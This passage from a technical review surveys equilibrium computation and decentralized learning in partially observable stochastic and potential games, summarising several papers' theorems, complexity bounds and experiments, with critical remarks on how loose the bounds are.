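Their theorem covers several sharing arrangements, such as players who share all observations and actions with a delay of one step. For these, the planner finds an ε-Nash equilibrium if the game is zero-sum or cooperative, and an ε-correlated or ε-coarse-correlated equilibrium if it is general-sum. The running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. The numbers can still be enormous. A version that learns the model from play has a bound of

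$$(AO)^{\,C c^{-4}\log(SHO/(c\varepsilon))},$$

where $S$, $A$ and $O$ are the numbers of states, joint actions and joint observations, $H$ is the horizon, $c$ is the observability fraction and $C$ is an unspecified constant. For a game the size of the two-player tiger problem with ten steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about $10^{45}$ even if $C$ is 1.

Liu and Zhang also prove that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard if either sharing or observability is missing. Sharing alone is not enough, because players who share everything and have the same reward are in effect a single player solving a POMDP.

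Sharing information also changes the game. In hidden matching pennies, sharing with a one-step delay would let player 2 learn where the coin is before guessing. The theorem therefore suits cars from the same fleet better than opponents who want to keep information private.

An equilibrium can be a poor plan for a team, so Liu and Zhang also look for the best joint policy by replacing the equilibrium computation at each step with a joint maximisation. That maximisation is NP-hard even for two players, but they show it becomes tractable under extra conditions, for example in teams with the kind of chain of command that Peralez and colleagues studied.

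In Liu and Zhang's experiments, the learned policies averaged 13.06 on the two-player tiger problem over three steps and 20.89 over four. Players who share every growl can expect at most about 13.0 and 22.7, respectively, while a team that shares nothing can expect only 4.80 over four steps. Two earlier methods based on common information scored −4.76 or lower at every horizon from three to seven. On the box-pushing problem, Liu and Zhang write that their method consistently did better than both, but at horizon 3 it scored 62.78 and one of the earlier methods scored 64.22.

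### Sampling instead of listing states

Liu and Zhang's planner requires a list of all the hidden states. *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games* avoids this requirement by sampling next states from a simulator, but only for players who see the state. Becker and Sunberg (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods*, extend sampling to players who don't see the state. Their method builds a tree whose nodes are joint histories and stores a fixed number of weighted sampled states, called particles, at each node.

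1. The solver draws particles from the starting distribution.
2. For each joint action, it moves every particle forward with a simulator.
3. For each joint observation, it multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of that observation.
4. For each player, it groups the nodes that look the same to that player, so that the player's strategy must treat them alike.

A player's belief given only its own history depends on the other players' strategies, but the distribution over states given everyone's actions and observations does not. The solver can therefore build the tree before any strategies are chosen. For zero-sum games, it then runs a version of counterfactual regret minimisation that tries all of one player's actions and samples everything else.

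Becker and Sunberg prove that strategies with a small Nash gap in the sampled game probably have a small gap in the real one. The extra error depends on the horizon and the number of particles, but not directly on the number of states, which can be infinite. The theorem requires finite sets of actions and observations. It covers general-sum games, although their solver does not.

They call their bounds "extremely loose". With the 100 particles per node in their experiment, the formula for the probability of success gives a value far below zero for any useful accuracy, so it guarantees nothing. The formula also seems to undercount policies. For one player with two actions, two observations and three steps, it gives 21, but there are 128 deterministic policies. Correcting this would increase the number of particles required, but that number would still not depend on the number of states.

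Becker and Sunberg tested the solver on a game of tag in a continuous plane. Each player sees only which quadrant the other is in relative to itself and can move in six directions, and the pursuer scores by coming within 0.1 of the evader. The solver planned five steps ahead with 1,000 iterations, and the run was repeated 100 times. Both players' strategies were highly random. No POMDP planner would produce such strategies, since a POMDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. Becker and Sunberg estimated exploitability by using POMCP, an online POMDP planner, to search for the opponent's best reply. POMCP can miss that reply, so the true exploitability may be higher than the estimate. The method still becomes intractable with many actions or long horizons.

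### Learning in potential games

Some general-sum games do have a single function, called the potential, that a solver can increase step by step. In these potential games, whenever one player changes its strategy, its expected reward changes by the same amount as the potential. Teams are a special case, with the common reward as the potential. The two firms also play a potential game, in which the potential is 3 if they match, 2 if each adopts its own favourite and 0 if each adopts the other's favourite. Firms that take turns improving their own reward always end up matching, but the standard they reach depends on who moves first.

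Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, study potential games with decoupled dynamics. Each player has its own hidden state, which only its own actions affect, and observes only that state through noise. The players interact solely through their rewards. They don't communicate, but all of them follow the same learning procedure. In each round, a player

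- plays many episodes with its current strategy and some random exploration,
- estimates from them the rewards and transitions for each recent window of its own history,
- and shifts part of its probability towards the action that looks best after each window.

Shifting only part of the way prevents the players from endlessly reacting to each other's last change. Under a forgetting condition, restricting the players to windows of $m$ steps adds at most

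$$8H^2(1-\rho)^{m-1}$$

to the Nash gap, where $\rho$ is the rate of forgetting. Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that with high probability, at least one round produces an ε-Nash equilibrium, after a quasi-polynomial number of episodes that does not grow exponentially with the number of players. The theorem doesn't identify the round. It also assumes that the strategies visited during learning cover the situations that a best reply would reach, which is hard to check in advance.

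Their main experiment has two users sharing a radio channel over six steps. Each gets a very noisy signal of whether it has a packet to send, and both lose reward if they transmit together. The forgetting rate is about 0.004, so the error bound is above 280 for every window length, although no player can earn more than 6. In practice, the Nash gap fell by one to two orders of magnitude within about 20 rounds, and longer windows gave smaller final gaps. Each round used 100,000 episodes, whereas the theorem requires more than $10^{28}$ for a gap of 0.1, even with its unspecified constants set to 1.

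In a second experiment, two agents crossed a small grid with a narrow passage, and the forgetting condition did not hold. Agents with a window of one step averaged a joint reward of about −19, while those with windows of two and three steps averaged 5.15 and 5.32.

Requiring decoupled dynamics excludes the two-player tiger problem, where either player's choice can reset the shared state. Requiring a potential function excludes almost all conflict between players. A zero-sum game has a potential function only if neither player's choice affects how much the other gains by switching actions, so matching pennies has none.

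*Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Yang and Doan, 2026) allows coupled dynamics but requires the players to share some information. Each player compresses what it knows into a finite internal state and improves its strategy by gradient steps. Over $T$ iterations, the average Nash gap is at most a term proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ plus a constant that depends on the information lost in compression. This constant can exceed the largest possible gap. With two players, a discount factor of 0.95 and a potential between −1 and 1 per step, a compression error of 0.01 makes the constant at least 62, while the gap cannot exceed 40. The theorem also assumes that the players know exactly how much better each action is than their current strategy.

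*Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) keeps the decoupled dynamics but does not require a potential function, so rewards can be arbitrary. However, each player must see its own state exactly. The players learn from one continuous run of play, and their average gain from switching to any fixed strategy falls roughly as $1/\sqrt T$. Their play therefore approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, but it reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium only under an additional stability condition. The learning time depends on the size of each player's own state space, so ten players with ten states each have 100 states in total to explore instead of $10^{10}$ joint states.
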